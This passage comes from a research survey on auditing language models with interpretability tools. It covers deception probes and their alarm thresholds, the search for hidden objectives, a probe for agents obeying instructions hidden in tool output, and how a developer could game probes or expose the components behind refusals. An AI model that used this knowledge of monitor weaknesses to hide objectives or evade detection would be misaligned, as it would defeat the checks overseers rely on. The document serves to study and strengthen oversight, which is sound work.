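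Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, on a task that involves tracking names in a sentence. It was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, according to earlier work. They found others when they edited facts a model had learned. They do not reject the method, because they also found a direction that further experiments supported.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations most people find sensible. They attribute the examples to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its searches. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the dispute is about what the explanation is for. A direction like this is useful to a developer who wants to change a model's answers,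 but not to an auditor who needs to say how the model normally reaches them.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a behaviour has only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total, most of which contradict one another.

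Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, so a large model that handles many tasks might have fewer explanations for each. Nobody has been able to count the explanations in a language model.

Two circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for copying a token from earlier in the text, but some came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. These circuits had different connections, but the connections that seemed specific to rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models,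 a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance.

The tests might have been too weak to detect a real difference. To rule this out, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the mechanisms in those models. They also found that a common, looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. That test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected.

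These results make it hard to compare two audits. The auditors may report different circuits for the same computation, or both accept a single circuit that combines two mechanisms. To find out, they would have to test each auditor's circuit on the other's prompts.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that one feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" may become separate features for investment banks and river banks. That can be an improvement, but a larger autoencoder can also make a feature less reliable. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. An auditor who used the S feature as a detector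 would miss such words, although a linear probe for the same concept can reveal the omissions.

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Leask and colleagues compared two autoencoders of different sizes for the same model. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. So if an auditor finds no feature for deception, the autoencoder may just have been too small to have one.

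The features researchers find also depend partly on chance. Training starts from random values, and Barez and colleagues report that changing only these values often leaves fewer than half of the features the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary. This is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden objective, which would probably appear only rarely in ordinary text. Barez and colleagues recommend publishing how stable the features are across several training runs, and treating any one set of features as an approximation rather than the model's true components.

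### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing. If a method explains such a network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, its explanations are not evidence of what the trained network learned. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a popular family of methods that highlight the pixels supposedly most important to an image model. The study found that these methods were not sensitive to whether the model had been trained.

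Sparse autoencoders need the same check. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder could find a feature that is active on legal vocabulary. Labeling the feature "legal vocabulary" would be accurate, but the label would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. Lan and colleagues list failing to test against random models as a common fault of interpretability studies. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends comparing a trained model with its own random starting point, and warns against trusting an explanation merely because it is sparse or makes intuitive sense.

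### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that such problems recur because researchers make causal claims without stating what must be true for their experiments to support them. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not open a normally dormant route, and this assumption failed in Makelov's examples. Research with sparse autoencoders assumes that the features are the model's own units, rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. A good test score does not establish either assumption.

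In May 2026 Lin and Liu published two audits of the literature. For the first, they chose ten papers to cover the main methods, and one coder examined them. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them. None included a test that could have proved its causal claim wrong, though three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions that link the two, and three did so with some caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

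For the second audit, two coders independently classified 30 papers. The table shows how often they agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they always agreed.

| Question about each paper | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
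| Does it include a test that could prove the claim wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it treat a good score as proof of a cause? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Nineteen papers treated a good score as proof of a cause when Lin and Liu settled disagreements strictly, and 26 did when they settled them leniently. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published critiques have made researchers more careful with patching.

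This second audit is weaker than it looks because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero in 30 means very little, although Lin and Liu call it their robust finding. They also take the low agreement about assumptions as a sign that papers state them unclearly. They may be right, but unclear coding rules would produce the same result. The first audit is better evidence because it searched the main text, but it covers only ten papers, all classified by one person.

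The proposal that Lin and Liu make does not depend on these counts. They want conferences to ask authors who make causal claims to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it.
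5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Authors might respond with boilerplate, which Lin and Liu ask reviewers to watch for. Authors could also avoid the rule by dropping causal language. That would still be useful in an audit, because a developer would have to admit that its evidence shows only an association. Disclosure helps sceptical readers see what to check, although it cannot make an assumption true.

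### What the benchmarks measure

Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Barez and colleagues describe three of the best known. MIB tests how well a method finds circuits and locates particular variables within a model. SAEBench tests how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations and how useful their features are for practical tasks, such as removing gender bias. AxBench tests how well a method steers a model towards a chosen concept.

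Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs has the best average score on MIB, though similar methods are still competitive. EAP-IG-inputs uses calculus to estimate the importance of each connection instead of patching the connections one by one. SAEBench has produced no clear winner. Barez and colleagues report that an autoencoder design that rebuilds activations better with the same number of active features is not reliably better at practical tasks, and that the results vary with the measure. A standard that prescribed one type of autoencoder would therefore be premature.

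AxBench scores have the same limit as any steering result. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a method can find a hidden objective. Researchers need exercises with planted behaviours, such as *AuditBench*, to test that.

Barez and colleagues also complain that methods with overlapping uses are scored on different scales. They propose judging all of them on five questions. Do the importance scores match real effects? How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? Does it survive new random seeds and reworded prompts? Are the parts it names really responsible for the behaviour? Can people use it? For the fourth question, two of the measures are, in simplified form:

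necessity = 1 − (score without the part ÷ normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the part ÷ normal score

Suppose a model normally scores 90 on a task, 30 without a certain circuit, and 72 with only that circuit. The circuit's necessity is 0.67, the share of the score lost without it, and its sufficiency is 0.8, the share kept with it alone. If the model had a backup route and still scored 85 without the circuit, the necessity would be only 0.06, even if the model normally relied entirely on the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours have such backup routes.

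### Testing a narrow claim

Researchers can test a narrow claim about a model thoroughly without having a complete or unique explanation of the model. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, a behaviour can have many valid explanations without this being a problem, as long as the one in use lets people predict or control it.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified the circuit that a model uses for arithmetic written in digits, and measured whether the model also used it for problems written in three verbal formats. Models that did not use the circuit almost always failed, while those that did sometimes succeeded. This measure predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. Although the circuit may be one of many that would fit, the prediction based on it held up in a test that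 could have shown it to be wrong.

The accuracy guarantee for the permutation networks is also a narrow claim, and a better explanation of those networks would not invalidate it. Such a guarantee would be much harder to produce for a frontier model, which has far too many possible inputs to list and often no exact definition of a right answer. Claims about detectors are more practical. If a company says its probe catches 95% of a specified kind of cyberattack request and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, an auditor with labelled prompts and access to the probe can check both figures, even if the auditor and the company disagree about how the model works.

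The claim that a model has no hidden objective is difficult to narrow in this way. A developer could report that its detector found nine out of ten planted objectives, and outsiders with the same models could verify that. But they would not know whether the detector would find objectives that nobody planted at the same rate, because the tools' success in the LASR Labs experiments depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models.

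## What would a standard have to specify?

When a company reports that its probe catches 95% of dangerous requests, outsiders can check that figure only if they know which model the company tested, which prompts it used, and what score raises an alarm. A standard would specify these details before testing. A usable standard needs at least nine parts.

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
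|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the model does, and in what circumstances | Readers take the evidence to prove more than it does |
| Model version | Which weights and software the auditors tested | The developer releases something different |
| Method | Which measurement to use and how to score it | Two auditors get opposite answers |
| Test data | Who holds the prompts and what they cover | The developer tunes the model or probe to the test |
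| Controls | What the result has to beat | The method would find the same thing in an untrained network |
| Thresholds | What counts as a pass, and why | The developer picks a bar after seeing the score |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and how to treat it | A lucky sample passes |
| Reporting | What the auditors publish | Only successes appear |
| Revision | Who can change the rules, and when | The rules go out of date, or change during an audit |

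Seth and Sankarapu cover most of these parts in a pilot protocol, which they published in May 2026 as a proposal without trial results. It is written as a contract between a developer and an independent verifier, and it has six elements:

1. P1: the developer makes a claim in a fixed form.
2. P2: the developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence, alongside ordinary test results.
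3. P3: the verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance.
4. P4: the verifier repeats the tests inside a secure enclave, so the weights stay secret.
5. P5: the two sides fix a limit on computing power before they start.
6. P6: the verifier publishes a report whatever the outcome.

One example is a claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. A developer might submit it under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

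### The claim and the model version

Under P1, the claim must say that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and the verifier must be able to check this using prompts it holds. "The model is safe" would not qualify. Neither would "the model has no hidden objective", because no set of prompts can settle it. This is a problem for Seth and Sankarapu, who want internal evidence because output tests cannot support claims of absence. Their example, however, is a claim that output tests can largely settle. Internal evidence could add a reason to expect refusals on prompts that nobody has tried.

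P1 also doesn't define "reliably" with a number. If a model refuses all 1,000 of the verifier's prompts, the verifier can be 95% confident that the model fails to refuse no more than about 0.3% of similar prompts. At a 0.3% failure rate, 3,000 out of a million dangerous requests would succeed. A regulator might accept that for some subjects but not for biological weapons.

The context needs to be specified just as carefully. Under *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), auditors should define the system boundary, the failure modes, the deployment contexts, the assumptions and any justified exclusions. The boundary matters for refusals because many products screen prompts with a separate filter. If the filter blocks a request, the product has refused, but probing the model won't show why. The claim should also specify whether it covers long conversations, other languages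 and deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

None of the six elements covers the model version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends versioned records of models, and notes that findings about which directions or layers control refusal apply to particular model families. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Users would still have to trust that the model answering them has that hash. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm the match without revealing the weights.

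### Three lines of evidence

The first line of evidence for the refusal claim is a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for the forbidden help. As with any probe, a high score would not show that the model refuses because of this information.

The second line is meant to supply that link. The developer uses activation patching to find components whose removal lowers the refusal rate below a set level.

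The third line compares the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that stage and not in pre-training. This test could fail a sound model. A model probably learns to recognise questions about biological weapons in pre-training, from ordinary text, and safety training then teaches it to refuse them, so the probe might work equally well on both versions. A better comparison would test whether the connection between recognising the request and refusing it is new.

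Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that the protocol might replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific. A probe can score well, and removing a circuit can have the predicted effect, even if the model's safety depends on something else. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive and that agreement among three gives some protection. They make a similar point about gaming, since a developer could train a model to have a tidy representation that a probe reads easily but that has little effect in real use.

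That protection depends on how independent the three lines of evidence are. All of them may rely on the same labelled prompts, and the third can reuse the direction found by the first. If every dangerous prompt in the set contains technical vocabulary and no harmless one does, the probe could learn to detect the vocabulary, patching could find the components that respond to it, and the comparison could show that safety training strengthened that response. All three would agree, even though the model might still answer a dangerous request written in plain language.

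### Where the thresholds come from

P3 requires the probe's AUROC to be at least 0.95, the effect of removing the components to be at least 1.5 standard deviations "of the refusal-rate distribution", and the before-and-after difference to be greater than zero. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones. This is a sensible safeguard, because a developer that chooses its own auditor could otherwise negotiate weaker thresholds.

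The 0.95 floor draws on the Apollo Research study of deception probes, which reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. It is slightly below the lowest result in that one study and was not derived from how many errors a safeguard against biological weapons can tolerate. The safeguard also has a different task, which is to recognise dangerous requests. P3 calls for testing on "held-out concealment scenarios", which suit a claim about deception but have little to do with that task.

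Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the 1.5 standard deviations, and the wording allows very different readings. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous prompts. If the standard deviation measures how much the refusal rate varies between batches of prompts, it might be 1 percentage point. Removing a component would then pass the test if it lowered refusals from 98% to 96.5%. If it measures the variation between single prompts, each counted as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, or 14 points, and refusals would have to fall to 77%.

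The third floor is a very weak test because two noisy measurements of something unchanged will differ slightly, and the later one will be higher about half the time.

### Why a passing score can mislead

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how far a detector with a high AUROC can fall short at a fixed threshold. For each task, Gao used one group of harmless cases to set a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, and then applied it to new cases. The detectors in this table combined activations with the text of the prompt.

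| Task | AUROC | Meets a 0.95 floor? | Cases caught | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a high-stakes prompt | 0.957 | Yes | 64% | 0.7% |
| Predict whether a small Llama model will refuse | 0.935 | No | 72% | 2.4% |

The tasks and false-alarm rates differ, so the second detector is not necessarily better. But a regulator who saw only that the first had passed a 0.95 floor would not know that it missed more than a third of the cases. Gao also tested a probe on AI agents that might obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats 38 as too few for a formal verdict.

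Rare events make the problem worse. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which concerns AI-generated images, gives the formula for the share of alarms that are true:

share of true alarms = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of cases that are positive, t is the share of positive cases the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (1% of the other 999,900 responses), so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% while the detector still caught 95% of the deceptive responses.

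The AUROC does not depend on how common deception is, so it would be the same if half of the responses were deceptive. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore asks researchers who report what share of alarms are true to state the rate of deception they assume. This rate is rarely known precisely, so a standard could call for results at several plausible rates.

A standard that sets an error rate should also say what happens after an alarm. Ten thousand false alarms may be acceptable if they only cause a second, more expensive model to reread 1% of the responses, but they would be much harder to accept if each one blocked a user or sent a case to a human investigator.

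A standard should also specify what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole task. An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of triggering at least one. A developer could truthfully report the 5% figure while false alarms interrupted two in five of its customers' harmless tasks.

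### How much test data a threshold needs

Establishing a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless examples. A verifier could set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless prompts. More than 5% of all harmless prompts would score above that threshold only if every prompt in the sample scored below the top 5%. With 59 prompts, the chance of this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum for certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 prompts, and the 0.01% limit in the deception example requires about 30,000. The prompts must also be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of 50 questions would not be enough.

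In one test on agents using business software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and declined to set a threshold. The detector therefore raised no alarms, and Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero. A standard needs an "insufficient evidence" result for such tests, as well as pass and fail.

Even with enough data to set a threshold, the error rate can change later. In the test with hidden instructions, Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms below 10%. On new cases, the false alarm rates were 19–20%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance, so the new cases evidently differed from the original 100. Users' prompts will also differ from an auditor's, so somebody has to measure the error rates again after release.

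A measured AUROC also has a margin of error. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.95 measured on 50 dangerous and 50 harmless prompts could be off by about 0.04 in either direction. With 500 of each, the margin is a little over 0.01. P3 does not specify a sample size, or whether the 0.95 threshold applies to the measured score or to the bottom of its margin. On the small sample, a probe whose true AUROC was 0.93 would have a fair chance of passing, and a better chance if the developer could repeat the test with new samples.

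P1 requires the verifier to hold the test prompts, which stops the developer from training on them. Test prompts can also end up in the training data by accident. Of the 969 requests in the published test set for predicting refusals, 207 also appeared in the training set. Gao repeated the analysis without them and the results hardly changed, but nobody could have known that without checking. The verifier's prompts also have to cover the claim's full context, including unusual cases, and the verifier will need new prompts once a developer has seen the old ones.

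The pilot's most surprising omission is control experiments. For the refusal claim, a verifier could fit the probe to scrambled labels and repeat the analysis on an untrained network. The harmless prompts should include some that use the same vocabulary as the dangerous ones, such as questions about vaccine production. A detector that reads only the text is another useful control, because it shows whether access to the model's internals adds anything. On high-stakes prompts, adding activations to Gao's text-only detector raised its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised the share of cases caught at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%. Adding activations did not help on the test with hidden instructions.

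Gao proposes that every claim about a detector of this kind should state eight things:

- what the detector predicts;
- what information a rival method could have used at the same moment;
- which cases count as the same one and so must not appear in both training and testing;
- when the detector reads the activations;
- whether an alarm applies to a step, a response or a whole task;
- which rival method it has to beat;
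- how the researchers set the threshold;
- what the detector and its mistakes cost.

This list is more useful to a regulator than the 0.95 floor, although it is longer and covers only detectors. Gao's studies used small models and few cases, and none of the detectors met all of Gao's conditions for use as an alarm.

### Repeating the tests and publishing the result

In P4, the verifier repeats each test using the developer's published code and records any departure from it. This would catch invented or accidental results but might miss a bad method, because the same code will repeat the same mistake.

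Lan and colleagues show the difference with an invented audit of a medical study. The study claims to have found the components that a model uses to label a patient's description as urgent when it suggests a heart attack. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and the exact model, and read the original and altered prompts. They check that altering the symptoms changes the model's answer, then reproduce the main results with new random seeds and equivalent prompts. The study passes these checks, but it had measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components that looked important have no effect or the opposite one, so the central claim fails.

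As a simplified example, suppose "urgent" and "non urgent" both have a logit of 2 and all other words together have a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is then 21%. A patch that lowers the logit for the other words to 0 raises it to 47%, although the two labels are still equally likely.

An audit that only reproduced the results would have passed this study. The ninth step in Lan and colleagues' general ten-step checklist for activation patching is to repeat the analysis with altered prompts and with different metrics, seeds and kinds of prompt. P4 should give the verifier an explicit right to run these checks.

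P5 limits the computing power used for such checks. Seth and Sankarapu suggest the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, running for a day. Fixing the limit in advance keeps compute use from growing and prevents a hostile verifier from running tests until one fails. The verifier reports how much it used. A day on one chip is plenty for a linear probe, but training an activation oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 GPU-hours. If the limit allows only one run of the developer's code, the verifier can confirm the result but not challenge it.

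Model size is a bigger obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching on models with 405 billion or more parameters "aspirational", along with comparisons that need the model from before safety training. P2 requires such a comparison, so for now a developer could not complete the protocol on the largest models. A pilot would have to start with the probe and limited patching.

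Under P6, the verifier publishes a verdict of reproduced, partially reproduced or not reproduced, with the evidence, thresholds and record of the work. This is probably the most valuable of the six elements, because a public record of failures would show how often such evidence holds up. But P6 would not reveal whether a developer had tried ten probes privately and submitted the best, or dropped a claim before the audit began. Requiring developers to register a claim and a method before running any tests would make both harder to hide.

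Full publication could also do harm. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a report locating the components behind a model's refusals might help someone disable them. The risk is serious if the weights are public or stolen. A standard could let the verifier publish the scores and verdict but share the components' exact locations only with people who need them to check the work.

### Guidelines that researchers can revise

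Seth and Sankarapu start with a contract and leave the methods fairly loose. Lan and colleagues, whose proposal appeared at ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics, start with the methods. They pair common faults in interpretability studies with checks that an auditor could make. Some of their examples would apply directly to the refusal claim:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The study shows only favourable examples | Use random or complete data, and report the negative cases |
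| The circuit changes with the format of the prompt | Repeat the test with several templates and datasets |
| The network has backup routes | Remove several components in different combinations |
| The explanation projects a human-like story onto the model | Describe what the components compute or cause |

These guidelines are meant as a starting point for researchers to develop on the proposed Wikipedia-like platform. The platform would host debates over the guidelines, along with replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Audit bodies would then choose from the guidelines that survived debate. The platform could also trace each claim back to its assumptions and alert people following the claim if an experiment refuted one of them.

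Besides MIAME, biology's minimum reporting rules, Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a system that methodologists and clinicians developed together to rate the quality and certainty of medical evidence. An interpretability standard needs both reporting rules and a way to rate evidence. P6's verdict covers only whether the verifier reproduced the result. A rating like GRADE's would separately assess how strongly that result supports the claim. The invented heart attack study would have done well on P6's check but badly on a rating like GRADE's.

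Lan and colleagues answer the objection that the field changes too quickly for standards by arguing that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last, as good programming habits have outlived particular software tools. To address the concern that rules would discourage new methods, they want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, each with a logical and empirical justification. They also stress that passing a checklist does not make a study correct.

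The platform's practical weakness is that it has no active users yet, and researchers gain more from publishing new papers than from checking old ones. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing portfolios, similar to programmers' GitHub profiles, would help reviewers' careers. They leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them.

A guideline that anyone can revise at any time also fits poorly with P3, which requires thresholds to be fixed before the test. Numbered and dated editions would solve most of this problem. Auditors would name the edition they used, and a change would apply only to later audits. If researchers found a serious flaw in a method, the body in charge could mark the earlier results that depended on that method, as the platform would do for research claims through its warnings.

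### Making the result usable

A regulator or a biosecurity specialist may be unable to judge a list of model components. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses this with eight requirements, from defining a safety property to checking a fix. Experts in the subject define the property, and technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits. Someone then translates the explanation into the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour it covers. If the developer fixes a fault, auditors verify that the fix lasts and look for side effects.

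For the refusal claim, biosecurity specialists would decide what counts as detailed help, a decision P1 leaves to the two parties. If the audit found that the model answered some requests when they were phrased as fiction, the developer might retrain it. The auditors would then check that the fix still worked after later training and that the model had not started refusing ordinary biology questions. P1 to P6 end with the published verdict and contain no step for repairs.

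According to the ICML paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find the relevant circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate what they find into an expert's concepts while measuring how much of the model's behaviour the translation covers. The first failure makes audits slow and expensive, and the second affects what a regulator can conclude from them. For example, auditors might find a circuit that accounts for refusals on 70% of the test prompts and describe it as "recognises requests for dangerous biology". A regulator who saw only that description would probably assume that it covers every refusal. Reporting the 70% figure as well would let a specialist ask which requests make up the other 30% and test those first.

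## How could an outsider inspect a model whose weights are secret?

An ordinary user of a model such as Gemini sends text and gets text back. Methods that examine a model's internals need at least its activations, and some need a copy of the weights or permission to overwrite the activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing a model without such access to doing biology without a microscope.

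Developers of closed models have strong reasons to refuse outsiders access to the weights. Training them costs a great deal, and anyone who copies them has the whole model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards. It reports that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

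Trade secrets can leak even if nobody copies the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders could use the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens to work out details of its size and architecture. Access to activations and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output) could help them reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

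### What a layer of activations gives away

How much information an audit leaks depends largely on what data the auditor takes away. If a layer has 8,192 activations per token, stored at two bytes each, one token produces 16,384 bytes and a 1,000-token prompt produces about 16 megabytes. A probe can reduce all of that to a single two-byte score.

Raw activations reveal the most about secret weights when an outsider has them from both before and after the same step. Suppose the step multiplies an activation vector x by a secret matrix W to give y = Wx. Each row of W has 8,192 unknown numbers, and each token gives one equation per row. With x and y for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens, or about 270 megabytes of data, the outsider could solve for the whole matrix. Real models are harder to copy because rounding makes the equations inexact and a layer combines several steps, some of which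 are not simple multiplications. A developer would still have reason to limit downloads.

Probe scores are safer, but they can also leak activations. An auditor who chooses the probe's coefficients could set the first to 1 and the rest to 0, and the score would be the first activation. With 8,192 such probes, one for each position, the auditor could recover the whole vector. The developer therefore has to check the probes, limit how many scores an auditor can request, or release only a summary, such as the AUROC over 1,000 prompts.

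An auditor who gets only a summary may not notice that a probe has learned to detect vocabulary instead of danger. A good arrangement would let auditors run many analyses and controls where the model is hosted, and restrict only what they can take away.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two scales published in January 2026 describe how deeply outsiders examine a model. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company.

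| Level | Access to the model | Duration | Does it permit interpretability work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, and versions without safety training or filters | At least 20 business days | No |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, control over sampling, and further training on the evaluator's data | At least 20 business days | Not clearly, since its list omits activations |
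| AL3 | Also full access to activations and gradients | More than 20 business days | Yes |
| AAL-1 | Queries, written reasoning and logits | Weeks to a few months | No |
| AAL-2 | Partial access to the internals of key systems | Months | Some, such as looking for sandbagging |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models | Several years | Yes, extensively |
| AAL-4 | Also inspection of weights and hardware, with safeguards against deliberate deception | Continuous | Yes |

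AL2 is ambiguous about whether an auditor can view activations. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as grey-box access, and their general classification counts viewing activations as grey-box, but they list activations only under AL3. A developer could therefore grant "AL2 access" and still leave the auditor unable to run a linear probe. A contract for an interpretability audit should name both the access level and the permitted operations, such as reading or overwriting the activations at layer 40.

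The assurance levels cover much more than the model. At AAL-2, for example, auditors also interview staff, read records of safety decisions and check that the company has deployed the model they examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about one model and miss a riskier one that the company uses only internally. Interpretability doesn't help here, because an auditor has to know a model exists before examining it.

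Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels, which allow the most interpretability work, might be ready later with significant investment, AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

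### Four arrangements compared

A developer can provide the same level of access in different ways. The four main options differ in what they expose and whom each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What may leak | What must be trusted | Model size now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Whatever the contract allows, including weights | Anything visitors remember or copy | The visitors, and the developer's account of which model is running | Any model the developer can run |
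| Interface for approved experiments | The results of those experiments | Secrets pieced together from many results, and the auditor's prompts | The developer, to run each experiment honestly | Any model the developer can run, once it has built the interface |
| Secure enclave | Results that both sides agreed to release | Those results, or everything if someone breaks the enclave | The chipmakers, the cloud provider and the software | One GPU in the pilot with a closed model; 397 billion parameters in a speed test |
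| Remote research service | Any activations the user requests | Saved activations, and the weights if the host's security fails | The host | 405 billion parameters, with open weights only |

### Working on the developer's premises

A visit could begin with background checks and confidentiality agreements. The developer would then give the auditors monitored computers and temporary accounts to use in a "clean room", an isolated space for handling sensitive material. The system would log every file the auditors open, and staff would review anything the auditors want to take away. Companies already use clean rooms to examine each other's books before a merger.

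Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site inspection because the developer keeps full control of the weights. They think it is hard to arrange across borders, because no international body can inspect AI the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, and governments may suspect foreign visitors of spying. For now, they suggest voluntary visits.

The developer owns the machines, so it may be able to see the auditor's test prompts and train later models on them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, but that is difficult to guarantee on the developer's own machines.

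### An interface that runs approved experiments

With an interface, the auditor works remotely:

1. The developer publishes a list of permitted operations, such as reading a layer, applying a probe or adding a steering direction.
2. The auditor writes an experiment with those operations and submits it along with the prompts.
3. The developer's system checks the experiment and runs it alongside the model.
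4. The system returns the permitted results and keeps a log.

If the list is broad enough, the auditor can do almost everything that full access would allow, except copy the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, Garçon, which Anthropic built for its own researchers. It lets them run any code inside large models on a remote cluster. A version for outsiders would need tighter limits, because unrestricted code could copy the weights.

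Many of the threats that Tlaie and Farrell list for remote evaluation are ordinary mistakes, such as an access key posted in public or an evaluator falling for a phishing email. Bau and colleagues propose monitoring use and capping downloads, which would limit the damage from such mistakes but would not let the auditor verify that the developer had run the experiment on the right model.

### A secure enclave

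A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to keep a developer's weights and an evaluator's prompts secret from each other. In outline, the method has five steps:

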